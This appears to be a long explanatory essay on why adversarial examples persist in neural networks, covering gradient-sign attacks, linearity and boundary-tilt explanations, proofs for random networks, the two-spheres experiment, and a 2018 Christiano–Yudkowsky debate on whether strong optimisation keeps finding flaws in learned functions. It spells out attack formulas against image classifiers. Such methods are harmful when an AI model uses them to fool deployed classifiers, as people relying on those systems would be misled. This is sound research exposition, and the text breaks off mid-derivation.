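# Why adversarial examples persist in neural networks, and whether better fitting can remove them

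## What adversarial examples are, and what it would mean to learn the distribution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err, without changing how a person would judge it. The usual case is a photograph that a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) labels correctly. An attacker lightens some pixels and darkens others by amounts too small for a viewer to notice, and the network then gives the altered photograph a different label, often with high confidence.

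Two research groups independently reported the effect in 2013, according to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). Researchers have since proposed several explanations, including that networks are too nonlinear, that they are too linear, that they had too few training examples, and that they rely on patterns in images that people don't notice. These explanations differ on whether a network that fitted its data better would stop making these mistakes.

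In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), the programmer and essayist Zack M. Davis gives two reasons to care about a network's failures on specially constructed pictures, even if it does well on every picture anyone would naturally take. First, many applications have to handle inputs from people who may want them to fail. Second, a network that seems to recognise birds may have learned an odd-shaped set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds, in which case its makers are wrong about what they have built.

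### One derivative for training, another for attack

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and returns a probability for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 grayscale pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The decision boundary is the surface in that space where the classifier's answer changes.

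A loss function turns the quality of an answer into a number. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so that a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Write the loss as L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), x for the input and y for the correct label. Training by gradient descent means computing the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and moving all of them a small step in the direction that lowers it:

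θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η is the step size. Engineers repeat this step over many examples. This is curve fitting on a large scale, which is why networks are also called function approximators.

An attacker computes the other derivative. With the parameters held fixed, ∇_x L(θ, x, y) gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and a small step uphill makes the answer worse:

x′ = x + α ∇_x L(θ, x, y)

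The smoothness that makes the network trainable is the same smoothness that makes it easy to attack.

A large enough change can turn any picture into any other, so a claim about robustness needs a limit on the change. Researchers call this limit the perturbation budget, write it ε, and measure it with a norm, a rule that gives a size to a list of changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, gives an L-infinity size of about 0.004 and an L2 length of about 1.5. Two photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance, by Davis's figure. In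 *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes finer than 1/255 of the range, because the file format discards them.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attacks within the budget. The reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist.

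### The 2013 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the widely held assumption that a network which labels an image correctly will give the same label to all images very close to it. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they sought the perturbation r of smallest L2 length for which the network assigned l to x + r, while keeping every pixel of the altered image between 0 and 1. This is hard to compute exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the label l, and tuned the weight. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In one set of photographs, they got AlexNet, a leading network of the time, to label every altered picture an ostrich.

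Random noise is far less damaging than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

The group also split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained a network on each. Adversarial examples made for one network raised the other's error rate only a little, to 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for noise of similar size. Enlarging the same perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the error rate to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise. This tendency of an example made for one model to fool another is called transfer, and it suggests that accidents of a single training run are unlikely to be the cause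 of adversarial examples.

That left the puzzle of why a network that generalises well to new images fails right next to almost all of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets", so rare that a test set never contains one, yet spread through the space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with a classifier that labels positive irrational numbers and negative rational numbers "positive", and all other numbers "negative". A number drawn from a continuous distribution is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every test, even though it makes mistakes arbitrarily close to every point.

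Training could not produce such a strange rule in its literal form. Many networks compute piecewise-linear functions, and a finite number of flat pieces cannot interleave right and wrong answers that finely. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets altogether and argued instead that many tiny changes add up in a nearly linear model. But a region can also have probability zero simply because no data ever fall in it.

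### Three things "learning the distribution" can mean

The input distribution describes how likely different inputs are in the setting where a model will be used. Its support is the region of input space to which it assigns nonzero probability. When people attribute adversarial examples to a failure to learn "the true distribution", they may mean any of three things by learning it.

The most modest sense of learning the distribution is giving correct labels on typical inputs, those drawn from the input distribution. Learning theorists measure this by the population risk, the average loss over fresh draws, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]. We can't compute it exactly without the full distribution, but a held-out test set gives a decent estimate. Clean accuracy is the version of that estimate that counts correct answers. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a function may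 fit well in average squared error and still behave poorly wherever the probability is negligible.

A more demanding standard is to label correctly every input that a person would label. This includes pictures no camera has ever taken, such as a cat overlaid with a faint, precisely arranged speckle, which people still label as a cat. Adversarial examples are by definition failures to meet this standard, and they need not be typical inputs. The standard is awkward to apply because a program can search for inputs with high loss but, as Davis observes, a person has to judge whether they still look normal. Researchers work around this by setting a perturbation budget, ε, and assuming that no smaller change alters the human label.

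Literally learning the distribution would mean learning a correct density, a function p(x) that gives every input its right probability. A model with a correct density could flag the speckled cat as something that practically never occurs, but the density alone would not determine its label. With separate densities for cats and dogs, Bayes' rule picks the class by comparing them, but where both are exactly zero it gives 0/0, which is undefined.

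Unlimited data would make these distinctions disappear only if the data included every possible input. *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) relies on this condition when it calls it almost trivial that a model with infinite data and sufficient capacity would have no adversarial examples, since the model could memorise the right class for every possible input. There are 256^784, or roughly 10^1888, possible MNIST-sized images with 256 grey levels per pixel. Nearly all of them look like static, so even an endless supply of real handwriting would leave most of them out.

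### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

People who expect better fitting to remove adversarial examples often start from the universal approximation theorem. Let K be a closed and bounded region of input space and g any continuous function on it. Then for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a network f with a single hidden layer such that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ at every point x in K. The nonlinear function inside the network can be any continuous function that isn't a polynomial, but the hidden layer may have to be enormous.

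Zhao gives a simple construction for approximating a one-dimensional function g to within δ. The function is defined between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant ρ, meaning that its output changes by at most ρ per unit of change in its input. Zhao cuts the interval into pieces of length δ/ρ and assigns one hidden unit to each cut. Each unit switches on when x passes its cut and adds the amount by which g has changed since the previous cut. The running total always equals g at the last cut passed, so it is never off by more than δ. About ρ/δ units are enough.

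Copying this with boxes is infeasible in many dimensions. Just two boxes along each of MNIST's 784 axes makes 2^784 boxes, about 10^236. Well-behaved targets can be approximated with much smaller networks. Zhao describes a theorem of Andrew Barron's under which k hidden units achieve a squared error of order 1/k without a grid. This error is an average, so the guarantee is weaker than a bound at every point.

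Robustness requires the bound to hold at every point. Suppose g is a continuous score that is at least 1 wherever a person would say "cat" and at most −1 wherever a person would say "dog". Such a score exists as long as the two regions are some distance apart. A network that stays within 0.5 of g throughout K then agrees with people on every cat and dog in K, including the speckled ones. So a network without adversarial examples exists, at least in principle. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to defend deep networks, since a shallow linear model can't be constant around each training point and still give different answers at different points, whereas a network with a hidden layer can. They also noted that the theorem doesn't show whether a training algorithm will find the robust function, and that nothing in the ordinary training objective favours it.

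The theorem concerns the largest error anywhere in K, whereas training reduces the average error over a sample. A region that contributes nothing to that average therefore does not affect the fit.

### An example with all the data on a line

Take inputs with two coordinates, x1 and x2. All the data lie on the line x2 = 0, spread evenly between x1 = −2 and x1 = 2, and the correct label is the sign of x1. The model is

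f = x1 + k·x2

and its answer is the sign of f. On the data the second term vanishes, so f equals x1 whatever the value of k. Every k fits perfectly, on the training set and on any test set, however large.

When k = 100, f is 1 at the point (1, 0) and 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1 at (1, −0.02). The answer flips although x1, the only thing that determines the label, hasn't changed. The distance from a data point to the decision boundary is |x1|/√(1 + k²), here about |x1|/100, so an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.02 can flip every point in the data set, which makes robust accuracy zero even though clean accuracy is 100 per cent. With k = 0, the same attacker could flip only the points within 0.02 of the origin.

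More data of the same kind don't help, because every new point also has x2 = 0. More training doesn't help either. The derivative of f with respect to k is x2, which is zero at every data point, so gradient descent leaves k at its random starting value. Even a perfect density estimate would give (1, −0.02) zero probability under both classes, so it wouldn't help set k. Something other than the fit has to determine k, such as a penalty on large parameters, which would pull it towards zero. Adding training points off the line, with labels copied from their neighbours, would do the same. Adversarial training works roughly this way, by perturbing the training inputs to raise the model's error.

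*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) studies the general case, where data lie on manifolds (curved surfaces of lower dimension than the space around them). It finds that adversarial examples exist even when a classifier is perfect on the manifold. The paper emphasizes codimension, the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. The line in the plane has one such direction, while a set of images may have hundreds.

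Now suppose the data are slightly spread around the line, with x2 equal to +0.001 or −0.001 at random, and k is still 100. The second term shifts f by 0.1 in one direction or the other, which lowers clean accuracy to 97.5 per cent. Robust accuracy at the budget of 0.02 is still only about 2.5 per cent, but a smaller k now fits the data better. To cut its ordinary error a hundredfold, to 0.025 per cent, a model would have to reduce k to 1, and its robust accuracy would then be nearly 99 per cent. Better fitting therefore doesn't help when the data lie exactly on the line, but it removes nearly all the adversarial examples when the data are slightly spread around it, provided that training gets far enough to remove the last few errors.

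### The argument over "squiggles"

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the early experiments that classifiers with excellent test results were not learning the underlying concepts that determine the correct label. They compared these classifiers to a "Potemkin village", convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake at points of low probability. They were especially disappointed because computer-vision researchers had been using distances inside these networks to measure how similar two images look, yet the networks put images that nobody could tell apart into different classes. They did not think the fault was permanent, and hoped for optimisation methods that could train models to behave more stably around each point, which suggests that they expected little from better scores on natural images alone.

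The question came up in a 2018 debate about AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had a plan for training trustworthy AI systems that relied on ordinary machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in a comment that Davis quotes at length. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce functions that mostly match what their designers want but have "weird squiggles" near ordinary-looking inputs, of the sort that adversarial examples expose. He reasoned that training on a loss produces a function that does fairly well on that loss, rather than the exact function the designers had in mind. He thought a powerful AI system would make the problem worse, because it searches hard for outputs that achieve a goal, and strongly optimised outputs are unusual. He also thought that no amount of computing power that could exist in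 practice would remove the squiggles.

He also predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build artificial general intelligence out of machine learning, nobody would have a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent that lacked squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence". He hoped Goodfellow would prove him wrong, and said he would recommend giving Goodfellow $1 billion if he could use it productively.

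Christiano replied that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. He said models can do badly on data unlike their training data, and the natural response is to train on the new data and repeat. He thought adversarial examples probably persist because the networks are too small. Classifying every perturbation of every natural image takes a more complicated function than classifying most of them, so the smallest network that gets them all right is bigger and needs more data. He wrote that with a large enough network and enough data, adversarial training "would probably be robust to adversarial perturbations", and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. He worried more about rare catastrophic failures, which he hoped a system could avoid by keeping a very wide margin around dangerous actions, without having to reproduce any complicated boundary exactly.

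If Christiano is right, robust accuracy at a fixed budget should rise towards clean accuracy as adversarially trained networks and their data sets grow. If Yudkowsky is right, a strong enough search should keep finding failures in the best systems of the day. Both could happen for quite some time, because a budget limits the attacker, and the powerful intelligence Yudkowsky has in mind has no such limit.

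In Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist repeats the argument about squiggles, and an optimist answers that adversarial examples often correspond to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on natural data but can be reversed by a small perturbation. If so, the squiggles come from the data rather than from a crude optimiser, and adversarial training has a fair chance of removing them. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024), he argues more broadly that a network is a fit to its data, so engineers surprised by its behaviour should look harder at the data. One reader objected that no theory can yet predict which functions gradient descent will find. A tiny circuit can compute whether a few fixed positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones, but neural networks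 are very bad at learning this rule from slightly noisy labels. Yet networks learned protein folding, even though people had tried and failed for decades to find regularities in it. The objection means that the existence of a simple robust function is weak evidence that training will find it.

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis reviewed the experiments published up to 2024 and found evidence for both sides. He was most impressed that images made to fool adversarially trained networks also changed what people said they saw. To his "inexpert eyes", this suggested that better and perhaps more expensive methods might remove the squiggles after all.

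A commenter on the essay was unconvinced, because adversarial training needs a description of what the attacker may do and correct labels for the altered inputs. Both are easy to provide for a speckled photograph, because the change is small and the original label still applies. For an AI system that searches over possible states of the world, there is no obvious limit to specify, and people would have to supply the labels. Asking them is slow, and they may be fooled by adversarial examples of their own.

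## The panda image: small changes that add up in a nearly linear model

The best-known adversarial example began as a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled it "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern of coloured static with no value larger than 0.007, and GoogLeNet labelled the resulting image "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so the two pictures look identical.

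Szegedy and colleagues had run a slow optimisation for every image they attacked. The panda needed a single derivative. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and multiplies by the budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

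The method worked on every kind of model the group reported in detail. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a softmax classifier (a linear score for each digit, turned into probabilities) to 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15 per cent wrong at ε = 0.1. The MNIST changes are easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. The group defended changes this large by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without trouble.

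### Why small changes add up

Take a linear score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η, which is the sum of the terms w_i η_i. If no η_i may exceed ε in size, each term is at most ε|w_i|, and it reaches that value when η_i has the same sign as w_i. So the best attack is η = ε · sign(w), and it moves the score by

ε(|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁

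The sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁, is the L1 norm of w. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method produces this perturbation, so no other attack within the budget can change the output more.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.007 as in the panda image. Each input then adds only 0.00007 to s, but together they add about 10.5. If s is the logarithm of the odds of "gibbon" against "panda", an image with a score of −5 ends up with a score of 5.5, and the probability of "gibbon" rises from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

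If each change has a random sign instead, the terms mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The chosen change moves the score √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as a random one of the same size per pixel, which is why networks can classify noisy images correctly and still fail under attack. For the same reason, training on noisy images gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random ±0.25 added to each pixel, and it still got 86.2 per cent of the adversarial digits wrong. Training on adversarial digits cut the figure to 17.9 per cent, but only against this one-step attack. Attacks that take many small steps succeed more often.

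A deep network isn't linear, but the argument only needs it to be roughly linear over a distance of ε. The group thought this likely because engineers deliberately build networks that way to make them easier to train. The most common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive inputs on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and gradients travel well through it. When the group moved an image of a 4 steadily along the attack direction, the maxout network's ten class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. That counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, because the wrong answer should then come and go as ε changes.

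### Transfer, and the price of easy training

If a model misclassifies inputs throughout a broad region, an attacker doesn't need to choose a perturbation precisely. A perturbation made for one model also raises a second model's loss if it has a positive dot product with the second model's gradient and ε is large enough. The group reasoned that two models trained for the same task should have similar gradients, because both have learned roughly the weights that a linear classifier would learn from the same data. This would explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, and why different models often give them the same wrong label.

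To check, they made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models. When the softmax classifier also got a digit wrong, it chose the same wrong label as the maxout network 84.6 per cent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3 per cent. The gap fits the theory, but even the RBF network agreed far more often than the 11 per cent expected from random guessing among nine wrong labels. The group took this to mean that the RBF network behaves partly linearly. It could equally mean that the models had learned the same features from the data, as a later explanation holds. Averaging models didn't help much. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks, trained from different random seeds, got 91.1 per cent of the digits wrong when the attack targeted the whole ensemble.

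RBF networks score a class by how close the input is to a stored centre, so their confidence falls with distance, whereas a linear score grows more extreme the further an input lies from the data. Given 10,000 images of random noise, an ordinary maxout network assigned some digit a probability above one half 98.35 per cent of the time, and the RBF network never did. The RBF network still mislabelled 55.4 per cent of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on clean digits, so its low confidence was a warning that the label might be wrong.

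However, a shallow RBF network generalises poorly, because its units don't recognise a digit that has been shifted or otherwise transformed. The group tried deeper versions, and every model with enough curvature to resist the attack did badly even on its training set. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". If that is right, the obstacle is the training algorithm, and a better one might remove it.

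### Linear classifiers that resist attack

The arithmetic above is correct, but it leaves out the size of the classifier's score, |s|. A linear classifier gives the same answer under every change within the budget when |s| is greater than ε‖w‖₁. Adding inputs increases ‖w‖₁, but it can also increase |s|.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which raised the number of inputs about fiftyfold. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two classes. To make it misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits, they needed a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread over the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions gave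 the attacker no advantage.

They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 × 100 pixels, so the classifier has 10,000 inputs. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black (0) in one class and all white (1) in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. With those equal weights set to 1, the score is the sum of the 5,000 right-hand pixels minus 2,500, and the decision boundary is at zero. A black image scores −2,500. An attack that changes each pixel by at most ε can raise the score by at most 5,000ε, so it needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary. At that point the right half is mid-grey, and a person couldn't name the class either.

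The toy problem is artificial, as Tanay and Griffin admit, but it shows that linearity and high dimension don't produce adversarial examples by themselves. They attribute adversarial examples to a decision boundary that tilts until it lies close to the data. They measure the tilt as the angle between the trained classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. As the angle grows, a smaller change to the image is enough to flip the trained classifier's answer.

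Tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy if it tilts along a direction in which the images hardly differ from one another. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. Tilting the boundary towards the second direction, from 9 degrees to 81 degrees, changes the label of only 0.2 per cent of the data. If a boundary starts in the nearest-centroid position and tilts by the same 72 degrees, its distance from the class averages falls to about a third of what it was. The previous section's example of data on a line is the limiting case, where the variance in the second direction is zero and tilting does not reduce accuracy at all.

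Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. They replaced 5 per cent of the half-black and half-white images with noise, so that no general rule could classify every image correctly. An SVM with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, stayed within about 3 degrees of the nearest-centroid direction. Without the penalty, the SVM separated the training set perfectly by exploiting accidental differences among the noise images, and its boundary tilted by 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like static, much like GoogLeNet's, even though the SVM was linear. On images of 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in steps increased the angle from about 4 degrees to about 83, and test error was lowest at an intermediate setting.

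Better fitting with a well-chosen penalty improved both accuracy and robustness over the overfitted models, but the robustness disappeared once they rescaled the inputs. PCA whitening, a common preprocessing step, stretches the data so that every direction has the same variance. After whitening, the best-regularised SVM did slightly better on test digits, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, but it was far more fragile, and a perturbation with a length of around 10^−18 was enough to fool it. Rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening amplified them.

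The idea that deep networks fail in the same way was a hypothesis, and Tanay and Griffin said that nobody yet knew how to regularise such networks effectively. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that overfitting also does not easily explain transfer between networks trained on separate data. These networks could still partly share a tilt, because the directions of low variance are properties of the images rather than of any one training set. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

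### Measuring how straight a network is

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) set out to test what the linear explanation implies about real networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and a new piece begins wherever a unit switches on or off. Their algorithm finds every point where this happens along a straight line between two images, without sampling.

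They applied it to lines running from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version. These lines crossed many pieces, whereas both ends would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held literally. They also crossed more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two image collections, the median ratio was 1.36, with the middle half of cases between 0.99 and 1.76. A chain of many short pieces can still be almost straight, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error above 250 per cent. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer pieces than in ordinary networks, so the robust networks were more linear.

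This refutes the idea that the network is linear in every direction around each image. It is weaker evidence against a more limited version of the explanation, because the total change in a network's score depends only on the part of the gradient that points along the attacker's path. A gradient with thousands of components can change a great deal in other directions while that part stays large, and the nearly straight score lines in the 2014 experiment suggest that this often happens. The limited version is also consistent with robust networks being more linear, since a function that is almost constant around each image is also almost linear, with a slope near zero. A model is vulnerable when its slope is steep compared with its score, so "too linear" is a misleading description of the problem.

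An experiment by Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, fits this reading. They trained small MNIST networks with weight penalties of different strengths, on the theory that smaller weights would magnify a perturbation less. Under the fast gradient sign method, networks with smaller weights were clearly less confident, but their accuracy curves kept crossing, and no penalty strength was reliably more accurate. One would expect this in a linear model, because halving every weight and the bias halves both the original score and the perturbation's effect on it, so the same perturbations succeed and only the confidence drops.

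### Networks with random weights

Other work proves that adversarial examples exist in networks with random weights, as they have before training. The linear case shows why. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so for random weights w the score w·x is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Moving the input straight towards the boundary, where the score is zero, changes the score by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary is typically only about ‖x‖/√d away. For the 224 × 224 photograph, that is about 1/388 of the image's Euclidean length.

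It also shows where Goodfellow's group and Tanay and Griffin disagree. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the image's score grows like √n while the attacker's effect grows like n, so adding pixels makes the attack stronger relative to the score. If the weights line up with a difference that runs through the whole image, both grow like n, and adding pixels gives the attacker no relative advantage.

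*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extends the linear result to ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, moving along the gradient by a distance of about ‖x‖/√d (up to logarithmic factors) flips the sign of the output with probability approaching 1 as the dimension d grows. The result holds for every input distribution, including those for which a perfectly robust classifier exists, so the vulnerability here comes from the network rather than the data.

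Later proofs removed the odd condition on the widths. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with one hidden layer. If the input is scaled to have length √d, the output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 1. For smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied inside each unit), the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance. The function is therefore almost linear over a step of constant length, and such a step is enough to change the output's sign. This argument holds as long as the number of hidden units is less than exponential in d. ReLU units need a separate argument because their slope jumps, but the group found that a single direction, computed from the weights alone, works for different inputs to ReLU networks.

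Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), proved the same for any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is vastly wider than another. They also found that the result fails if the depth grows as a power of the input dimension, because a random ReLU network then computes something close to a constant, and a constant function has no adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu, in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), dropped the upper limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. This weaker version of the linear explanation is consistent with the measurements of Sotoudeh and Thakur.

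Most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Proofs for these networks came later. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, showed that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, including ReLU networks, but gave no method for finding them, and the guaranteed distance was larger than for ordinary networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to about ‖x‖/√d, where d now counts all the inputs. This is essentially the smallest possible distance, and one gradient step finds the example with probability at least 0.95. Their theorem assumes a fixed depth and a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU. It also requires the number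 of channels (values stored at each position) to be at least some multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions, in the input as well as in later layers. A colour photograph has three channels, so it probably falls outside the theorem.

These results all concern random networks, which haven't learned to give correct answers, so the theorems show that the output is unstable, not that the network makes mistakes. Training also lines the weights up with the data, which raises the score relative to the slope. In the half-black, half-white problem, a random linear classifier with no bias would typically have its boundary less than 1 unit from an image, while the trained classifier's boundary is about 35 units away.

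Ordinary training may well do less than that, because some weights can keep their random starting values, like k in the example of data on a line. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell even digits from odd ones. They scaled the digits to a length of 28, so that ‖x‖/√d was exactly 1. For most of the 1,000 digits tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away. Training had moved the boundary several times further out than the random-weight theory predicts, but the boundary was still close. Bartlett and colleagues listed as an open question whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and so fail for the same reason as random ones.

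## Two concentric spheres: a distribution that is known exactly

The theorems about random networks leave open what happens once a network has learned its task almost perfectly. Photographs can't be used to settle this, because nobody can write down the distribution they come from. Gilmer, Metz, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) instead used a simple artificial distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, which first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*.

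The inputs are points with 500 coordinates. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, both centered at the origin. Each point's label is the sphere it lies on. A perfect classifier only has to compute a point's distance from the origin and compare it with, say, 1.15.

The group trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, each used once. They then drew 10 million new points from each sphere, and the network labelled all 20 million correctly.

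The attack on the network starts at a correctly labelled point, takes many small steps that raise the loss, and after each step rescales the point to its original length. The result lies exactly on the original sphere, so its correct label hasn't changed, and it is as likely under the input distribution as any other point there. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Unlike the adversarial examples in the earlier case of data on a line, these lie on the data distribution.

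The group also plotted the network's classifications on two-dimensional slices through the origin. On a random slice, the decision boundary was close to the ideal circle midway between the spheres. On a slice through two of the worst errors, the network assigned every point of the outer circle to the inner sphere. Such slices are so rare in 500 dimensions that they hardly affect the error rate. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although a failed search doesn't prove there were none.

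### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

To find out how a network could be this accurate and still have errors so close by, the group trained a second kind of network, whose boundary they could write down exactly. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its input. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the network computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" when the sum is greater than 1. The boundary is an ellipsoid, and each coefficient α_i sets its length along one axis. A point on the inner sphere may lie entirely along axis i, where the sum is α_i, so α_i must not exceed 1. The matching point on the outer sphere gives 1.69α_i, so α_i must be at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

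This quadratic network reached a perfect solution when trained on 50 million points. When trained on a fixed set of 1 million, it still made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper gives the number of these coefficients as 325 in the text and 394 in a caption, and the error rate as about 10^−20 in one place and 10^−11 in the other.

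For example, suppose 250 of the coefficients are 0.4 and the other 250 are 1.2, so that all of them are wrong. On the inner sphere the squares z_i² add up to 1, and at a random point each group of coordinates contributes about half of that total. The network's sum is therefore close to the average coefficient, 0.8, and typically differs from it by about 0.025. The sum exceeds 1 only when the second group contributes more than three quarters of the total, which happens less than once in 10^16 random draws. On the outer sphere the sum is usually near 1.35, and errors are even rarer.

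An attacker can bring the sum to 1 by shrinking the coordinates in the first group by 29 per cent and enlarging those in the second by 22 per cent. This moves the point by only 0.26 and leaves its length unchanged.

For typical data, the network's output depends almost entirely on the average of the coefficients, so training on such data does little to correct them one by one. Gilmer's group saw this effect when they started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss on test points kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Extra confidence on points the network already gets right still lowers the loss, and errors this rare barely affect the average.

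The group estimated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62 per cent of the coordinates and still have an error rate of 10^−14. They also trained a quadratic network with half the hidden units that a perfect solution needs in 2,000 dimensions, and estimated its error rates at 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer one. With error rates this low, no ordinary test would have shown that the network was too small. The result gives some support to Christiano's guess that adversarial examples persist because networks are too small.

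### Why a few errors are close to everything

Gilmer's group proved that any classifier with a small error rate on the inner sphere must have errors near most points, whatever its architecture. Let μ be the error rate on that sphere, at most one half, and let d be the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Up to a constant factor, d can be no larger than

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

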